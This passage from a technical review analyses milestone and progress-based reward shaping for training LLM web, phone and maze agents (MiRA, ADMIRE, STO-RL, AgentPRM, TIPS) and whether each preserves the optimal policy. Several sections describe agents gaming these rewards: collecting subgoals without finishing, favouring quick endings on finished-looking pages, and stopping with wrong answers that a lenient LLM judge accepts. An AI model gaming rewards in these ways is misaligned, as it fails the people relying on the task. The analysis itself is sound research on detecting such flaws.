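MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The MiRA agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, compared with 25% for WebRL and 33% for an agent trained only to imitate demonstrations. But wrong terminations, in which the agent stops and gives an incorrect result, rose to about 31%.

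### Which terms fail to cancel

MiRA leaves out γ and doesn't set the potential to zero at the end. From step t of an attempt with n steps remaining, its progress rewards therefore add up to

α[P̄ − P(s_t)]

where P̄ is a weighted average of the progress scores still to come:

P̄ = (1 − γ)[P(s_{t+1}) + γP(s_{t+2}) + … + γⁿ⁻²P(s_{t+n−1})] + γⁿ⁻¹P(s_{t+n})

Exact shaping would give only −αP(s_t), so all of αP̄ is extra, and it depends on what the agent does. The bracketed part comes from the missing discount and rewards time spent on high-scoring pages. The last term rewards the agent for ending on such a page.

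The leftover can't exceed 0.3, though, because the weights add up to 1 and the scores lie between 0 and 1. An agent that starts on a page scored 0.4 and moves back and forth forever between it and a page scored 0.6 gains only about 0.03 in total. This limit makes MiRA's reward much harder to exploit than a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly.

Even so, 0.3 is enough to change some decisions. Suppose an agent on a page scored 0.4 can end its attempt in two ways:

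| Ending | Chance of success | Score of the final page | With MiRA's reward | With exact shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Quick | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 |

MiRA's reward favours the quick ending because that ending's final page looks more finished. Progress matters even more early in a long task. With γ = 0.9, a success on step 15 is worth only 0.23 at the start, less than the largest possible progress reward.

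MiRA also retrains the potential critic between rounds, but this is less of a problem because the program scores both pages in each step with the same version of the critic.

A less obvious problem is that the critic, V, learns only from success, which Wang and colleagues present as a safeguard. In the one-step part of the advantage, shaping cancels only if the critic has learned from the shaped rewards. Suppose two actions leave the chance of success unchanged, but one raises the progress score from 0.4 to 0.6. That action earns an extra 0.06, and V has no matching term to cancel it. This bias would remain even if MiRA included the discount and set terminal potentials to zero.

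The baseline argument doesn't fully apply to the other part either, because the baseline averages to zero when actions come from the current policy, and MiRA learns from stored attempts as well as new ones. Suppose the current policy chooses equally between two actions, but 80% of the stored steps contain the first. On a page scored 0.8, subtracting 0.24 then pushes against the first action by an average of 0.24 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.072, however good the action is.

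The paper places its milestone rewards outside the classical potential-based setting, but its description of the method says that the potential critic "does not bias the optimal policy" away from completing the task. The first statement is correct. The second doesn't follow from either the 1999 theorem or the proof in the paper's appendix, since MiRA uses a different reward from the one in the proof.

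MiRA may work partly because its milestone rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. With an exact potential and a well-trained critic, shaping rewards would leave the updates unchanged. MiRA keeps rewarding progress that its critic doesn't predict, which can help an agent that rarely succeeds.

### Milestones for phone agents

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method for training agents that operate Android phones by looking at screenshots. The paper does not claim policy invariance.

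When one of the agent's attempts succeeds, GPT-4o summarises it as a short list of milestones, which are essential steps such as "Input <Name> as the note name". If the agent later finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. During training, a small language model compares a description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if their similarity is above 0.75. In a test on 500 pairs of actions and milestones, this check was right 81.3% of the time. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took about 70 times as long.

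Let K be the number of milestones and k the number the agent has reached so far. The milestone reward M depends on whether the attempt eventually succeeds:

- In a successful attempt, M is the similarity score on steps that match a milestone and 0 on all others.
- In a failed attempt, M is k/K on every step, plus half the similarity score on steps that match.

The total reward for a step in training epoch E is

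R = outcome + 0.5 · format + 0.3 · 0.99ᴱ · M

The outcome term is 1 on every step of a successful attempt and 0 on every step of a failed one. The format term is −1 if the agent writes an invalid action and 0 otherwise. ADMIRE then compares each step's reward with those of all other steps in the group, so the agent can still learn from a group in which every attempt failed.

These were the success rates of an agent with 7 billion parameters:

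| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o judges every step | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 61.1% |

AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so ADMIRE solved five more than the agent with only the outcome reward. On the hard tasks, ADMIRE scored 19.0%, against 9.5% with only the outcome reward and 14.3% before training. Those percentages match four, two and three tasks out of 21, which is too few to show much about long tasks.

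The reward for failed attempts contributed most to the gain, but it is also the part that can change the optimal policy. At the start of training, a valid step in a successful attempt earns at least 1 and a step in a failed attempt earns at most 0.45, yet a policy that succeeds less often can still earn more on average. Suppose policy A succeeds in 50% of attempts and reaches no milestones in the rest, while policy B succeeds in 40% and reaches three of the four milestones in the rest. Late in an attempt, leaving aside the bonuses for matching steps, A averages 0.5 per step and B averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.535.

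The weight on milestones shrinks during training. After 150 epochs it is about 0.066, and B's average falls to 0.43, so A is better again. The fading weight in PIES serves the same purpose. But in ADMIRE's experiments, agents trained without the fading did no worse overall, and slightly better on MobileMiniWob++.

### A claim of invariance in STO-RL

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, use a language model only to plan. It divides a maze into K ordered stages, and a small neural network then learns to cross the maze from 1,000 recorded attempts. The potential is

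Φ(s_t) = −(t/T) · (1/k_t)

where t is the number of steps taken, T is the step limit and k_t is the current stage. The shaping reward includes the discount, and Gu and colleagues state that it preserves the optimal policy.

The paper's own proof shows why the milestone reward may not preserve the optimal policy. Because the potential is zero at the start, exact shaping would add nothing to the return of any attempt. Here, though, the potential isn't zero at the goal, so a success after n steps has an extra −γⁿ · n/(TK) in its return.

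That leftover doesn't put a longer success ahead of a shorter one. Discounting already favours the shorter one, and under the paper's condition on γ the leftover only widens the gap. The trouble comes from attempts that run out of time, which keep −γᵀ/k. Running out of time in stage 1 therefore costs three times as much as doing so in stage 3. Suppose T = 100, γ = 0.99 and K = 4, all successes take 20 steps, and the time limit ends the task:

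| Policy | Succeeds | Stage in which failures end | Task return | Return with STO-RL's shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| B | 55% | 3 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Like the bonus for lifting the vase, the shaping makes the less reliable policy look better. Setting the potential to zero at terminal states would fix this.

The potential also depends on time, but the network's input in the continuous mazes is only the agent's position and velocity. With the same T and γ, moving from stage 1 to stage 2 earns about 0.05 after 10 steps and 0.45 after 90, because a later move removes a larger accumulated penalty. The input doesn't distinguish early moves from late ones, so the network learns an average that depends on how slow the recorded attempts were.

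In a U-shaped maze, STO-RL succeeded in 68% of trials, compared with 47% for the next best method. In a larger maze, it succeeded in 55%, slightly below an imitation method's 58%, but its attempts were about 26 steps shorter on average. On two small grids, every method found the shortest route, and STO-RL found it soonest.

In the larger maze, some language models wrote plans that included a dead end as a stage, contradicting the paper's assumption that every successful route passes through every stage. Gu and colleagues still report competitive results with those plans.

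### Rewarding a rising chance of success

Some methods measure progress by the chance of success instead of counting milestones. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train a process reward model, which scores each step of an attempt as well as its result. They give the example of an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes the agent away from the page where it will post, but makes success more likely.

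Their model estimates an action's "promise", which is its Q-value, and its "progress", which is the change from the previous action's Q-value:

progress = Q(s_t, a_t) − Q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

If actions have predictable effects and the only reward comes at the end, the previous Q-value is also the value of the current state, so progress equals the action's advantage. Suppose an agent's chance of success starts at 0.3 and changes to 0.5, 0.4 and finally 1. Its progress is 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, which adds up to 0.7. A failed attempt from the same start would total −0.3. The two totals differ by 1, as do the task rewards for success and failure.

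A terminal potential therefore doesn't have to be zero if it equals the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The leftover potential then only increases the reward for success. Xi and colleagues train their model to predict the actual outcome on the last step, so an accurate model would meet this condition. MiRA's potential critic learns only from successful attempts, in which the last label is always 1, so it has no examples showing that a failed ending should score 0.

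In their main tests, Xi and colleagues used the scores to choose among candidate actions, without training the agent further. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 76.0% of tasks with the full model, 54.5% with a model that judged only promise and 57.0% with one that judged only outcomes. An agent that isn't learning from the scores has less opportunity to find errors in them, so these results don't show how reliable the scores would be as a training reward.

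*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question-answering agent after each turn for how much it has raised a second model's log-likelihood of the correct answer. If the second model's probability for that answer rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the rewards before discounting are about 1.61 and 0.59. The abstract describes this guidance as policy-invariant. That is strictly true only if the last turn's reward subtracts the final potential and the learner uses the same discount. Otherwise, the agent keeps a reward for raising the second model's confidence, even if its own answer is wrong.

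### Collecting milestones without finishing

An agent can complete every subgoal and still fail the task. When Wang and colleagues compared their generated subgoals with the results of a MiRA-trained agent, about 21% of the attempts that completed all the subgoals had failed. About 40% of the successful attempts had missed at least one subgoal, so some subgoals weren't necessary, and rewarding them could lead the agent to take detours.

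More direct evidence comes from changing the weight on progress in MiRA:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

The agent did worse with the largest weight than with no progress reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was overfitting to subgoals instead of completing tasks. Zheng and colleagues also found that ADMIRE's results declined when they raised the starting weight on milestones to 0.9, and suggest that the milestones were beginning to overshadow the task.

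Multiplying an exact potential by any number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so with exact shaping a larger weight could only have affected learning. These milestone rewards can also change which policy is best. Success rates may have fallen because the agents learned to collect milestones, or because the updates were noisier. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing whether the agents completed more subgoals as their success rates fell, which neither paper reports.

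The increase in wrong terminations is also hard to attribute to milestones. Wang and colleagues saw a tendency to stop too soon in all their trained agents, including those without progress rewards, although MiRA's reward for ending on a page that looks finished could also encourage it. They attribute the tendency to the large reward for ending successfully and to the language model that judges whether an attempt has succeeded. That model often accepts an attempt that reaches the right page without checking the details of the answer. Its judgment is the task reward, so even an exact potential would preserve the incentive to stop on the right page with a wrong answer.
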